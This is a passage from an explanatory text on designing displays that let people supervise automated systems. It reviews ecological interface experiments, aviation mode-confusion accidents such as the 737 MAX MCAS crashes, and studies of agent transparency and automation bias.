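The first experiments used DURESS (Dual Reservoir System Simulation), a computer model of a process involving flowing water and heat. Vicente and Rasmussen report an experiment that compared two displays of this process. The conventional display showed component settings and the variables the operator was meant to control. The ecological display showed the same information plus higher-level variables from the abstraction hierarchy.

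Novices and people with expert theoretical knowledge watched sequences lasting 25 to 30 seconds, then recalled the final values and diagnosed the state of the system. Some sequences showed normal operation, some contained one fault, and some were random and broke the laws of physics. The participants had no training in operating the process or diagnosing its faults, and they received no feedback on their answers, because the experiment was meant to test reasoning about unfamiliar events.

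Participants diagnosed the system's state better with the ecological display, but mainly if they were experts. Accurate diagnosis was associated with accurate memory for the higher-level variables, but not significantly with memory for the physical settings. Memory was worse for random sequences than for meaningful ones. Because the ecological display looked the same in both, Vicente and Rasmussen concluded that its visual form alone could not explain its memory advantage.

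The experiment is good evidence that higher-level information can help someone who already understands the physics. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the claim, because the participants only watched and the two displays differed in how much they showed as well as how they showed it. A fuller conventional display might have closed some of the gap. The small benefit for novices also suggests that seeing a constraint is not enough if the viewer doesn't know why it should hold.

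Later studies used DURESS II, a version that people could control in real time. *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* describes a six-month study, far longer than most display experiments, that compared an ecological display with one based on a piping-and-instrumentation diagram. Participants started up, adjusted and shut down the process, and dealt with routine and unusual faults.

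A three-year research programme on the simulation included four such long-term experiments. They varied the display's content and visual form, the type of training and the participants' existing abilities, so the display was one of several influences on performance. Borst, Visser and colleagues cite six-month studies in which students gained skill and knowledge while using an ecological display, and they ask whether such displays could help to build expertise as well as preserve it. They call the findings encouraging but note that the studies reported several limitations. Students controlling a simulation also do not represent professional crews well.

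*Designing for Adaptation* discusses a further weakness of interactive simulations, citing work by Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente among other studies that introduced faults while people were controlling a process. How hard a fault is to handle depends strongly on the state of the system when it occurs. Suppose the tank's inlet fails while 6 litres a minute are flowing out. An operator with 90 litres in the tank has 15 minutes before it runs dry, but one with 18 litres has only 3. If people using one display tend to keep fuller tanks, they will appear to cope better with the fault, even if the display did nothing to help them diagnose it. *Designing for Adaptation* calls for more tightly controlled experiments to complement the realistic ones.

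### Nuclear operators at a realistic simulator

Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008), in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, tested the method at a much larger scale. At Halden in Norway, six licensed crews from a 1,200-megawatt nuclear plant worked on a detailed simulator of that plant. Each crew had a reactor operator and a turbine operator. The researchers built ecological displays only for the turbine side, where steam generates electricity and condenses back into water, so the results concern the turbine operators.

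Each crew worked with three sets of displays. The traditional set was a computerised version of the plant's old wall panels. The advanced set added some graphics and small trend charts to the traditional diagrams. The ecological set followed Vicente and Rasmussen's method, but operators could still call up the traditional displays for anything it did not cover. Alarms appeared the same way in all three sets.

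Plant procedures could resolve the disturbances in only three of the six scenarios. Every scenario began with five to ten minutes of monitoring before the first alarm, followed by a longer period in which the crew dealt with the disturbances. Process experts had written down the best responses in advance, and during each run an expert scored how closely the operator followed them.

Averaged over all conditions, the display made no significant difference to performance (p = 0.41). The ecological displays had a clear advantage only when operators were monitoring before the first alarm in scenarios that no procedure covered. The interaction between display, scenario and phase was significant (F(2, 9) = 6.08, p = 0.02) and explained about 12% of the variation in scores.

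The result partly supports the central claim. The method is meant for unforeseen events, and an operator who notices one before the first alarm has more time to act. However, theory also predicted an advantage while operators were dealing with such an event, and Lau and colleagues did not find one. A display that shows a broken balance may help people notice it sooner without making it easier to decide what to do.

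The positive finding also calls for caution. Each crew met each pairing of display and scenario type once, so the key comparison rests on six performances with each display. The researchers also adjusted the scores for the workload operators reported, to isolate problem solving, but the workload ratings favoured the advanced and ecological displays over the traditional ones. Adjusting for something that the display affects can distort the comparison. The expert who awarded the points observed the operators directly, and so may have known which display they were using.

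Burns and colleagues analysed situation awareness in the same research programme and found a similar pattern. Operators had better situation awareness with the ecological displays than with the traditional ones in situations the plant's designers had not planned for, where operators could not rely on procedures. The ecological displays gave no such advantage when procedures were available. The researchers suggested combining ecological displays with others organised around particular tasks.

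Lau and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment by Greg Jamieson, with professional operators at a realistic petrochemical simulator, that agreed with many of the laboratory findings. In *The effect of display type on process control performance* (2009), operators' actions and comments indicated that an ecological display supported fast detection and thinking about functions, but they had not fully mastered it after a short period of training. The study concludes that different situations call for different features and that providing a variety of displays is a reasonable design principle. For example, an operator following a known procedure mostly needs the next step and its readings, and a picture of the whole heat balance may add little.

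### Processes without firm laws

Vicente and Rasmussen developed their ideas for industrial processes and wrote in 1992 that the value of these ideas elsewhere was an open question. They were optimistic, because in principle the ideas apply to any constraints that designers can describe. Users had responded very positively to a library search system based on similar ideas, but Vicente and Rasmussen did not consider this a sound basis for general claims.

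Designers have since applied the method to many kinds of system in a range of fields, and a review by McIlroy and Stanton (2015) found variation in how they had used the framework. Two displays called "ecological" may therefore have little method in common, which makes their results harder to combine. *Beyond Ecological Interface Design* (2014) reports that attempts to use the approach outside process control produced several usability concerns and misconceptions. *Ecological Interface Design* (2019), a review of more than thirty years of work, is more favourable and describes the approach as grounded in the practical realities of the work and tailored to what people can do.

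Some software has constraints as firm as the tank's. If 800 requests reach a web service each second and it completes 600, the number waiting should grow by 200 a second. If that number stays constant, the service is either dropping requests or miscounting them. An engineer could draw this the same way as the water tank. But the balance covers only the number of requests, so the display would look normal even if all 600 answers were wrong. No conservation law connects a request with the correct reply, so the designer would need some other standard, such as a sample of requests with known answers.

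The constraints on an organisation are more mixed. Money follows something close to a conservation law, since a change in a bank balance must equal the payments in minus the payments out. Vicente and Rasmussen also count legal and organisational policies as constraints, but people can break a policy without anything having gone wrong. If a hospital requires two signatures for an urgent purchase and a display shows an order with only one, the reason may be fraud, an emergency or a rule that the staff abandoned years ago. A designer could at least distinguish visually between relationships that must hold and those that people have only agreed to keep, so that a supervisor can tell which kind has broken before deciding what to suspect.

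## Showing what the automation is doing and what it will do next

An ecological display shows how a process is behaving, but automation can hide a fault in that process. Suppose engineers add a controller to the warm-water tank that opens the inlet valve further whenever the level drops. The tank then starts to leak. The controller lets in more water, the level stays on target, and the only sign of trouble is that more water is entering than the factory is using. If the leak keeps growing, the valve will end up fully open, and the level will fall because the controller can't let water in any faster.

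A supervisor who can follow both the controller and the water will anticipate this. Following the controller requires information about its inputs, processing and outputs.

| Part of the automation | What the supervisor needs to see | In the leaking tank |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The sensor values it is using, whether they are valid, and its targets | The level gauge reads 60 centimetres and a second gauge agrees; the target is 60 |
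| Processing | Its mode, how hard it is working and how much control it has left | It is holding the level automatically, with the valve 85% open instead of the usual 60% |
| Outputs | The commands it sends and whether they take effect | It has commanded 85%, and the valve is at 85% |

The valve light at Three Mile Island displayed an output poorly because it showed only the command sent to the valve. Other accidents have involved hidden inputs or hidden processing. Researchers have paid most attention to one part of the processing, the automation's mode.

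### Modes and automation surprises

The same action can have different results in different modes. The researcher Asaf Degani learned this while driving one rainy night. He set the cruise control to 40 miles an hour in slow traffic. When the rain stopped, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 for about ten miles, by which time he had forgotten about the cruise control. At his exit he lifted his foot, expecting to coast along the ramp and turn slowly at the end. When his speed fell just below 40, the cruise control cut back in. He lost control as the car sped into an intersection, which was empty.

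Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, show that a driver can understand the cruise control perfectly and still not know what the car will do next. A driver who has switched it on without setting a speed sees the same switches as one who has set 40 and is overriding it with the pedal. If both lift their feet, one car keeps slowing and the other slows to 40 and then speeds up again. To know which will happen, the driver has to remember whether he set a speed ten miles earlier, though a small light showing the set speed would remove that need.

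Aircraft modes are harder to track because many of them change without a direct command. The automation may switch modes when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or to keep it within safe limits, and a pilot's input can change the mode as a side effect. Such indirect changes have contributed to accidents, including the 1990 crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore, which is described in an earlier report from the same research programme, Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*. One of the three ways to enter a mode called "open descent" was to select a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. In that mode the engines go to idle, and the autopilot holds the chosen speed by lowering the nose. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not realise how close the aircraft was to the old target, and so had no reason to expect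 a change of mode. The crew discovered the problem 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

A mode can also change what a number means. On one airliner, pilots set the descent in a single window, as either a vertical speed or an angle. A descent of 2,500 feet a minute looked almost the same in the window as one of 2.5 degrees. At a ground speed of 150 knots, an aircraft descending at 2.5 degrees loses about 660 feet a minute, so a pilot who mistook the mode could descend nearly four times as fast as intended.

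An automation surprise begins when the pilot's idea of what the automation will do differs from what it is set up to do. The pilot is often surprised only much later, once the difference affects the flight, for example when the aircraft passes the point where it should have started descending. According to Woods and Sarter, the risk is greatest when automation acts without an immediate instruction, the user's mental model has gaps, and feedback about present and future behaviour is weak.

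### What pilots predicted and noticed in simulators

Sarter and Woods asked 20 airline pilots to fly a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had used the aircraft's automation in airline service and averaged about 1,000 hours on automated flight decks. The other six were finishing their training on the aircraft's automation. The researchers added events to the flight that tested known weak points, and asked the pilots questions during quiet periods.

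Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with routine jobs such as changing the route. The pilots did much worse in unusual situations. Just before take-off, the researchers asked the pilots how to abandon it at 40 knots. Sixteen described pulling the throttles back, reversing the engines and braking, but left out disconnecting the autothrottle, which below 64 knots would have pushed the throttles forward again. Only five pilots correctly named both main mode labels they should expect to see during take-off.

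Seven pilots entered a new target at least once without activating a mode to reach it. The researchers suggest that pilots were treating the system like a colleague who would only need to be told the new altitude. Eight pilots engaged the approach mode without first selecting a lower altitude and were surprised when the aircraft did not descend.

The researchers also cut off the glideslope, a radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Its symbol disappeared from the display, and some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the place where it had been. The researchers did not time the delay precisely, but it suggests that removing a symbol is a bad way to show a failure.

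The study shows that pilots who manage ordinary flights well can be unable to predict the automation when something unusual happens. Its figures do not measure how often pilots make such mistakes in service, because the situations were deliberately hard and some of the errors were wrong answers to questions rather than wrong actions. The pilots were also volunteers from one airline.

Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens also recorded where pilots looked in a study published in 2007. *What's it doing now?*, a Boeing presentation by Mumaw (2000), describes the design. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, who all flew only the Boeing 747-400, made a one-hour flight in a simulator. Events during the flight included new instructions from air traffic control and false mode labels inserted by the experimenters. The pilots looked at basic flight readings such as speed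 and altitude much more than at the mode labels, as the SEEV model of attention would predict for small labels that seldom change. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, or to notice automatic mode changes.

*Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* (Mumaw and Billman, 2023) describes an event in which experimenters put the aircraft into VNAV ALT mode during the cruise, when it should have been in VNAV PTH. Both modes keep the aircraft level, but only VNAV PTH starts the planned descent. Four of the 20 pilots made sure they had the right mode before the descent point. Of the other 16, 9 looked at the incorrect mode label and did nothing. Many of those who failed to descend as planned were surprised and did not understand why.

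Those nine pilots found the label, but they may not have taken in which mode it named, or they may have read it correctly without knowing what the mode would do. A brighter label might have helped in the first case but would have done little in the second. A display that showed the aircraft flying straight past the descent point could have helped in both.

### Silent compensation

A mode label can be correct without showing that something is wrong. It would not have shown the pilot in icy cloud that the autopilot was silently compensating for the ice. Woods and Sarter credit this idea to a 1990 paper by Donald Norman. Its title attributes the "problem" of automation to inappropriate feedback and interaction, not "over-automation".

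In the China Airlines Flight 006 accident on 19 February 1985, a Boeing 747 was cruising at 41,000 feet when its outer right engine lost power. The left engines then pushed harder than the right ones, which turned the nose to the right. The autopilot could not move the rudder, which would have corrected the turn directly, so it kept the wings nearly level by applying more and more left roll control.

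The crew concentrated on the engine and the falling airspeed. When the captain disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose, the aircraft rolled to the right and dived. It fell more than 30,000 feet in about two and a half minutes before he regained control at around 9,500 feet. All 274 people on board survived, two of them with serious injuries.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) attributed the accident to the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the flight instruments, and listed his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. It also concluded that the autopilot had masked the approaching loss of control. These findings are compatible. The captain could have watched the instruments more closely, disconnected the autopilot earlier and used the rudder. A display of how much control the autopilot was using would have given him a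 reason to do these things.

Taking over from automation is harder than it needs to be when a person does so late or unprepared, which Woods and Sarter call a "bumpy transfer of control". If an autopilot is holding the wheel 15 degrees to the left when it disconnects, the pilot has to hold it there at once. A pilot who has been watching level wings will not have felt the pressure this takes, as they would have when flying by hand.

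### The Boeing 737 MAX and its hidden input

Boeing 737 MAX crashes off Indonesia in October 2018 (Lion Air Flight 610) and near Addis Ababa in March 2019 (Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302) killed a total of 346 people. Both aircraft had software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal tail to lower the nose when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle.

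The aircraft had two of these sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time. The Indonesian investigators found that the left sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was misaligned by about 21 degrees. On the Ethiopian flight, according to the preliminary report, the left sensor reached 74.5 degrees while the right one never exceeded 15.3. MCAS lowered the nose as if the high readings were true, and lowered it again after the pilots had corrected it.

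All three rows of the table apply to these accidents. The faulty input was hard to identify because a warning that the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet, including the Lion Air aircraft. The processing was hidden. No display showed that MCAS was active, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals, so the Lion Air crew did not know it existed. The output was visible but ambiguous, since a wheel beside the pilots turned whenever the tail moved, including during normal flight.

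Other warnings made the diagnosis harder. On both flights the false reading made the captain's control column shake, falsely warning of a stall. The NTSB found that Boeing had tested how pilots responded when MCAS moved the tail by mistake, but without the other warnings a faulty sensor would set off. The test therefore left out much of the work of locating the cause.

Better displays alone might not have saved the second aircraft. By then Boeing had told airlines how to respond, and the Ethiopian crew did switch off the electric motor that moved the tail. But the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail enough by hand, and after they restored electric power, MCAS lowered the nose again. The crew had some idea of what was wrong but no workable way to redirect the automation, so this was a failure of directability as well as observability.

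Boeing's later software compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not activate MCAS if their readings differ by 5.5 degrees or more. This check is better than asking a pilot to compare two numbers in an emergency, but it cannot catch every fault, because both sensors can be wrong together. The crew also still needs to know when the automation has rejected its inputs and what the automation can no longer do.

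*Regarding Pilot Usage of Display Technologies*, by Daniels, Ferguson and colleagues, describes a display page that NASA built for this purpose and tested in a simulator modelled on the Boeing 787. The page shows the paths that data take through the aircraft, with valid data in green, usable but less accurate data in white, and invalid data in amber. When the airspeed becomes unreliable, it shows that the automatic flight controls are unavailable and that substitute values for speed and altitude come from other sensors. The crew can trace the fault from the bad input to its consequences on one diagram, and a shortened checklist appears on the screen below.

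### Displays of transitions, the future and patterns

Woods and Sarter argue that small improvements to the mode labels are unlikely to help much. They set three requirements for a new kind of display:

- **Transition-oriented:** it should give better feedback about events and changes, not just the current configuration.
- **Future-oriented:** it should reveal what ought to happen next and when.
- **Pattern-based:** pilots should be able to spot something abnormal at a glance, without reading and combining separate items.

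A text label meets these requirements poorly. On many Boeing aircraft, a box surrounds a new label for ten seconds to mark the transition, but a pilot who is busy during that time can miss it. Once the box disappears, nothing marks VNAV ALT as new. The label also doesn't show that the descent will not happen, and it differs from the right label by only one short abbreviation.

A moving map shows direction much better, because a pilot can see the turns ahead and any departure from the route without comparing numbers. Woods and Sarter present it as the model for other displays. But the map shows the route from above, so the route looks the same if a descent fails to start.

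A vertical profile display shows the flight from the side, with distance on the horizontal axis and altitude on the vertical. In the VNAV ALT example, it could show the planned path descending 20 miles ahead while the aircraft's predicted path stays level. The gap between the lines is an emergent feature that shows the problem and when it will matter. At 480 knots, the pilot would have two and a half minutes to correct the mode.

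Without that warning, the pilot might not notice the missed descent until two minutes after it should have begun. By then the aircraft would have flown another 16 nautical miles. If the plan had been to lose 33,000 feet over 110 miles, only 94 would remain, and the descent would have to be 17% steeper.

The display works only if the predicted line is based on the active mode. If the software drew only the programmed route, it would show a perfect descent that the automation was not going to fly. The pilots who entered targets without activating a mode would have been falsely reassured in the same way. Drawing the plan and the prediction as separate lines avoids this, though the prediction can still be wrong if the wind changes or a controller issues new instructions. Woods and Sarter also warn that vertical navigation is inherently harder to draw than a route, because it involves all three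 dimensions of space as well as time. Some airliners, including the Boeing 787, now have a vertical display.

A record of recent changes would help a supervisor answer "How did I get into this mode?" Sarter and Woods propose a history display that shows past instructions, the system's behaviour, and what it is predicted to do next. At Bangalore, such a display might have shown the change to open descent beside the altitude selection that triggered it.

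Pilots still have to notice a mode change when they are looking elsewhere. Displays can alert them through peripheral vision, which is poor at reading text but good at detecting movement and changes in brightness. In a 2001 simulator study, Mark Nikolic and Nadine Sarter compared the standard indications of uncommanded mode changes with two kinds of peripheral visual feedback. With both kinds, pilots detected more of the changes, responded faster, and did their other visual tasks no worse than with the standard indications.

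This is good evidence that the display itself contributes to missed mode changes, because the comparison varied the feedback and left the automation as it was. But a flash at the edge of vision only helps a pilot notice that the mode has changed. The pilot also needs to know what the new mode will do, such as how VNAV ALT will behave at the descent point.

A pilot can also look at a cue without registering it. Daniels and colleagues tested white X markers that appeared around the speed scale when the automation stopped controlling airspeed, using 26 airline pilots in crews of two. In one run the autothrottle disconnected without a sound, and the speed fell from 225 to 200 knots over 49 seconds before the crew acknowledged the problem. During that time the pilot flying looked at the markers, according to the eye tracker, but did not react to the falling speed. The researchers suggest that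 the pilot was inadequately trained on the markers or saw them without processing them. This single run doesn't show how well the markers worked overall.

### Warning before the automation reaches its limit

Woods and Sarter compare automation to a human co-pilot who has to hold the wheel further and further to the left. The co-pilot would probably mention it, and would be visibly straining even if they said nothing. Woods and Sarter say automation should likewise indicate when it is having trouble, when it is taking extreme action or nearing the end of its authority, and when two agents are competing for the same control, as the pilots and MCAS were for the tail of the 737 MAX.

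The simplest warning is an alarm at a fixed level of effort, but Woods and Sarter note that such thresholds are often too early or too late. Suppose an autopilot can turn the wheel by up to 20 degrees. If the wheel is now at u degrees and its angle is growing by r degrees a minute, the time left is

t = (20 − u)/r

Here are four situations on an aircraft whose alarm sounds at 15 degrees:

| Situation | Wheel angle now | Growth per minute | Time left | Alarm |
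|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice building slowly | 8° | 0.5° | 24 minutes | Silent |
| Ice building faster | 12° | 2° | 4 minutes | Silent |
| Engine losing power | 12° | 16° | 30 seconds | Silent |
| Uneven fuel in the wings, now stable | 16° | 0° | No limit approaching | Sounds |

The alarm sounds only in the situation that is not getting worse. In the situation where the engine loses power, the alarm will not sound for about 11 seconds, and less than 19 seconds will then be left. A display of time left would rank the situations better, but it would understate the fuel problem, in which the autopilot has only 4 degrees in reserve for a gust. The supervisor needs to see both the reserve and how fast it is shrinking.

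A graded display could start with an unobtrusive bar showing the wheel angle against its limit, with a mark for the angle predicted in two minutes. The bar might turn amber when five minutes remain before the limit, and a sound might follow at one minute. The display could also show which way the pilot would have to hold the wheel after taking over, which would make the transfer smoother.

If turbulence swings the wheel by 3 degrees every few seconds, the rate r will jump about and the warning will come and go. Averaging r over a minute steadies it, but the engine failure in the table leaves only 30 seconds. The designer could average over a short period for large, rapid changes and a longer one for small changes, and would have to test both settings against recorded flights.

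Feedback can also give too much information. If a sound plays every time the automation adjusts the tail, even for routine corrections, pilots will learn to ignore it. Woods and Sarter list other common mistakes, including voice alerts that play at the wrong moment and warnings that interrupt the crew while they are handling something more serious. They also caution against adding another indication each time a problem is found. Designers have to judge a new signal alongside everything else that may be happening when it appears.

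### Training and the number of modes

Some people in aviation blame automation surprises on poor training, and others on too many modes. Woods and Sarter observed that trainers tend to ask for simpler systems and designers for better training.

Solid evidence supports training. In the 737 study, five of the six pilots finishing their training forgot at least once to activate a mode, compared with 2 of the 14 experienced pilots. Five of the six trainees also could not explain how to program a temporary descent to avoid traffic, while every experienced pilot could. Mumaw's presentation lists common gaps in pilots' knowledge. Their courses taught them how to operate the automation, but not enough about why it behaves as it does or when to use each mode. Training can also reach pilots sooner than a new flight deck, because airlines keep aircraft for decades.

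However, experience did not fix the worst problems. Sixteen pilots gave the wrong procedure for abandoning the take-off. Only six pilots in the study were trainees, so at least ten of those sixteen were experienced. Sarter and Woods found major differences between the groups on only three tasks. Some pilots could state a fact about the automation afterwards but had not applied it during the flight. One said, "I never knew that I did not know this."

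Poor displays may cause part of this lack of knowledge. If a pilot cannot see what the automation is doing, years of flying will not correct a mistaken idea about it. Better training and displays would then depend on each other. The cruise control example shows that some interfaces leave even a perfectly trained user unable to predict what will happen next.

Reducing the number of modes would help with both problems. Pilots of the 737 had at least five ways to change altitude. Airlines disagreed about which modes were basic enough to teach, and manufacturers gave different names to modes with the same purpose. Modes are hard to remove because each has some customer who uses it. Woods and Sarter especially prioritize simplifying indirect mode changes. A designer could keep every way of changing altitude but make sure selecting a lower altitude never changes the mode as a side effect.

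The evidence best supports using each of the three remedies for a different part of the problem. Peripheral cues help pilots notice a change, training and predictive displays help them understand its consequences, and simpler modes reduce the number of changes they have to understand. No study here compares all three remedies on the same automation.

### Does the same thing happen in software?

Software automation can compensate silently too. Suppose a web service normally runs on 12 servers, and an automatic scaler can add more as traffic grows, up to a total of 40. A faulty update makes each request take three times as much computing. The scaler raises the number of servers to 36, so response times stay the same. A chart of response times will look normal until evening traffic rises by a quarter and the service needs 45 servers, five more than the limit. A chart showing 36 of 40 servers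 in use at a quiet hour would reveal the problem while there is still time to undo the update.

*Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software* (Nash, 2024) analysed reports in the VOID, a public collection of software incidents. Nash counted how often people had to intervene and coded the role that automation played in each incident: helping to detect the problem, contributing to it, hindering the repair or forming part of the solution. The same kind of tool appeared in several of these roles. Nash concludes that automation can unexpectedly make an incident worse and that people remain essential to resolving it.

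As in the aviation cases, people had to step in when automation reached its limits or added to the trouble. But this is much weaker evidence about observability, because the analysis did not measure how visible the automation's behaviour was. An engineer who understood the scaler perfectly and one who did not know it was running would both count as intervening. The search terms also included "alert" and "load balancer", so the set covers tools that vary widely in how much they do on their own. Researchers could reread the same reports and record when the engineers first learned what the automation was doing, and whether they learned it from a display or from the damage.

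## Showing why an automated system recommends or acts

A pilot who can see that the autopilot is about to descend may still not know why. The reason matters even more when software recommends an action and a person has to approve it. If a planning program recommends the longer of two roads for an urgent delivery, a dispatcher who sees only the chosen road cannot tell whether the program is avoiding an obstruction or has made a mistake.

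Transparency is the display of an automated system's goals, reasoning, predictions and uncertainty to its user. This information can show a supervisor why the system recommends or acts as it does, but it also gives the supervisor more to find and read on the screen. A transparency display improves observability only if it makes the system's recommendation easier to judge.

### Three levels of transparency in a route planner

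The dominant scheme in research on the subject is the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) set out for the US Army in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. An "agent" in this model is software or a robot that pursues goals with some independence. The model lists what a display should show about the agent to support each of the three levels of situation awareness (perception, comprehension and projection).

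In this example, the delivery is blood for a hospital, and the van leaves at 10:00.

| Level | What the model asks for | What the planner shows | What the dispatcher can judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goal, status and proposed action | Deliver by 11:00, using the north road (60 km) | Whether the planner has the right goal |
| 2 | Reasons and constraints | The south road is only 40 km, but a 06:00 report says its bridge is closed | Whether the reason still holds |
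| 3 | Predicted outcome and uncertainty | Arrival at 10:48, probably between 10:42 and 11:05, depending on fog | Whether the risk of being late is acceptable |

Suppose the police called the dispatcher at 09:30 to say that the bridge had reopened. If the screen showed only the first level, the dispatcher might never connect the call with the choice of road. The second level shows the assumption that the call overturns. The third level is useful even if the bridge is still closed, because the range extends past 11:00 and the dispatcher may want to warn the surgeon.

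Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may not need all three levels, only the proposed action and its predicted outcome. Bhaskara (2017) reviewed the early experiments in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, written for Australia's defence science agency, and noted that nobody had tested this suggestion.

The model specifies what a display should convey, and the designer decides how to draw it. Some of the designs that Chen and colleagues describe need hardly any text. One draws a proposed route as a dashed line, which becomes solid when the operator confirms it. Another shows an icon for each vehicle that could do a job. The icon is larger if the vehicle would arrive sooner and more opaque if it is better equipped, so the operator can quickly see why the planner did not choose the nearest vehicle.

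### Automation bias and appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Chen and colleagues add that a user can rightly reject advice and still fail by choosing another wrong answer. They don't expect transparency always to increase trust, since a display that reveals a planner to be unreliable should make people trust the planner less.

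Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, separate errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong directions, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the automation gave no alert. Explanations mostly help with errors of commission, because a system that has missed a problem has no recommendation to explain.

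In a 1992 simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, 75% of pilots using an automated checklist followed its instruction to shut down an engine that was not on fire, even though other cockpit indications contradicted it. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same error. In his talk *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*, Wickens (2021) compares automation to a tree, which helps while it stands and does damage when it falls, and more so the taller it is.

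In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) discuss the engine study and distinguish a weak form of the bias from a strong one. In the weak form, people follow the automation without consulting contrary evidence that is easily available. In the strong form, they know about the evidence and follow the automation anyway. A designer can counter the weak form by putting the evidence beside the recommendation. That would do little against the strong form, where people need a reason to doubt the automation itself, such as a record of its past errors in similar cases.

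An unchecked recommendation is not always a sign of bias, because operators may deliberately limit their checking to keep their workload manageable, as Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*. People also sometimes rely on automation too little. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research on "algorithm aversion", in which people who have seen an algorithm make a mistake stop using it even though it outperforms them.

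### How agreement can rise without better decisions

Suppose the route planner makes 100 recommendations, each a choice between two roads, and 80 of them are correct. Rejecting a wrong recommendation then always leads to the right road. Here is how dispatchers might respond to three displays:

| Display | Correct advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | Right decisions |
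|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 64 | 10 | 74 | 64 + 10 = 74 |
| Recommendation with a fluent but general explanation | 72 | 18 | 90 | 72 + 2 = 74 |
| Recommendation with a reason the dispatcher can check | 72 | 4 | 76 | 72 + 16 = 88 |

The general explanation raises agreement from 74 to 90, but dispatchers accept 8 more pieces of correct advice and 8 more pieces of wrong advice, so the number of right decisions does not change. With the checkable reason, agreement barely changes, but dispatchers make 14 more right decisions.

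The number of right decisions can also be misleading. If accepting wrong advice does five times as much harm as rejecting correct advice, the errors in the first row do 16 + 50 = 66 units of harm and those in the second do 8 + 90 = 98. A dispatcher who accepted every recommendation without reading it would make 80 right decisions, more than in either row. When most advice is correct, a display can improve the score simply by making people more compliant. Readers can tell compliance from judgement only if a study reports the responses to correct and wrong advice separately.

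### Experiments on unmanned vehicles and convoys

Mercado and colleagues (2016) did report them separately, in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*. Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, and for each mission a planning agent offered a preferred plan and a second one. Each participant completed eight missions on each of three versions of the display. In three of the eight missions on each display, the agent's preferred plan was wrong because of outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's intentions.

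Bhaskara gives the rates for the two fuller displays and their gains over the simplest one. Subtracting the gains gives the simplest display's rates. The last two columns combine the rates, given that the advice was correct in five out of eight missions.

| Display | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Right decisions overall | Advice accepted overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 68% | 64% |
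| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% | 63% |

People who saw only the plan made only slightly more right decisions than the 62.5% they would have made by accepting everything. Showing the reasons made them more likely to accept correct advice and to reject wrong advice. Adding uncertainty to the display did not significantly change how often they accepted correct advice, but they rejected wrong advice 14 percentage points more often. People accepted about the same share of advice with every display, so the improvement came from better choices about what to accept.

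This is the best result for transparency, but the conditions favoured it. The information supporting each recommendation was always accurate. The participants were college students, and they had frequent reminders to be careful because the agent was wrong three times in eight. Operators whose planner fails once a month would have less reason to read the explanation.

In *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), Stowers and colleagues repeated the study with a changed interface. Performance was again best with the fullest display. The repeat study had no plan-only condition, so it compared larger explanations with smaller ones.

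Experiments with a simulated convoy had less consistent results. A planner called RoboLeader recommended route changes while participants watched for threats and answered messages. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third saw the reason and the age of the report it was based on. The second group accepted wrong advice less often than the first, but adding the age of the report removed this benefit. The amount of explanation did not affect how often people rejected correct advice.

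The age of a report was useful to the dispatcher in the bridge example, but "1 hour" beside a fog warning could mean either that the fog had probably cleared or that the warning was the latest available. The researchers also considered this detail ambiguous. The dispatcher could compare the report with a second source, while participants in this experiment had little information about the alternative route. In a second convoy experiment, participants had information about both routes, but showing the reasons brought no clear benefit and seemed to hurt the performance of those who had described themselves as prone to complacency.

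### Time, workload and awareness

Decision times did not rise with longer explanations in Mercado's experiment or in the convoy experiments, but they did in Stowers's replication. In a target classification study by Helldin and colleagues, information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty improved performance but slowed decisions and increased workload.

In other studies, reported workload rarely changed. Bhaskara found no effect on workload in the three experiments that measured it with a standard questionnaire. Finding no effect does not prove there was none, and a questionnaire completed after a block of missions may miss a short overload at a critical moment.

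Direct tests of situation awareness are rarer. In one, participants monitored a robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. Showing the robot's predictions helped them understand its reasons and predict what it would do. Also showing uncertainty did not help further. *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, tested 34 ship navigators and found that a more transparent collision-avoidance system improved their situation awareness without raising their workload.

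In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues tested whether it helps to let users choose how much explanation they see. Greater transparency made people use the automation more accurately, but choosing the level themselves gave no advantage over a fixed setting.

### Nuclear operators and the wider evidence

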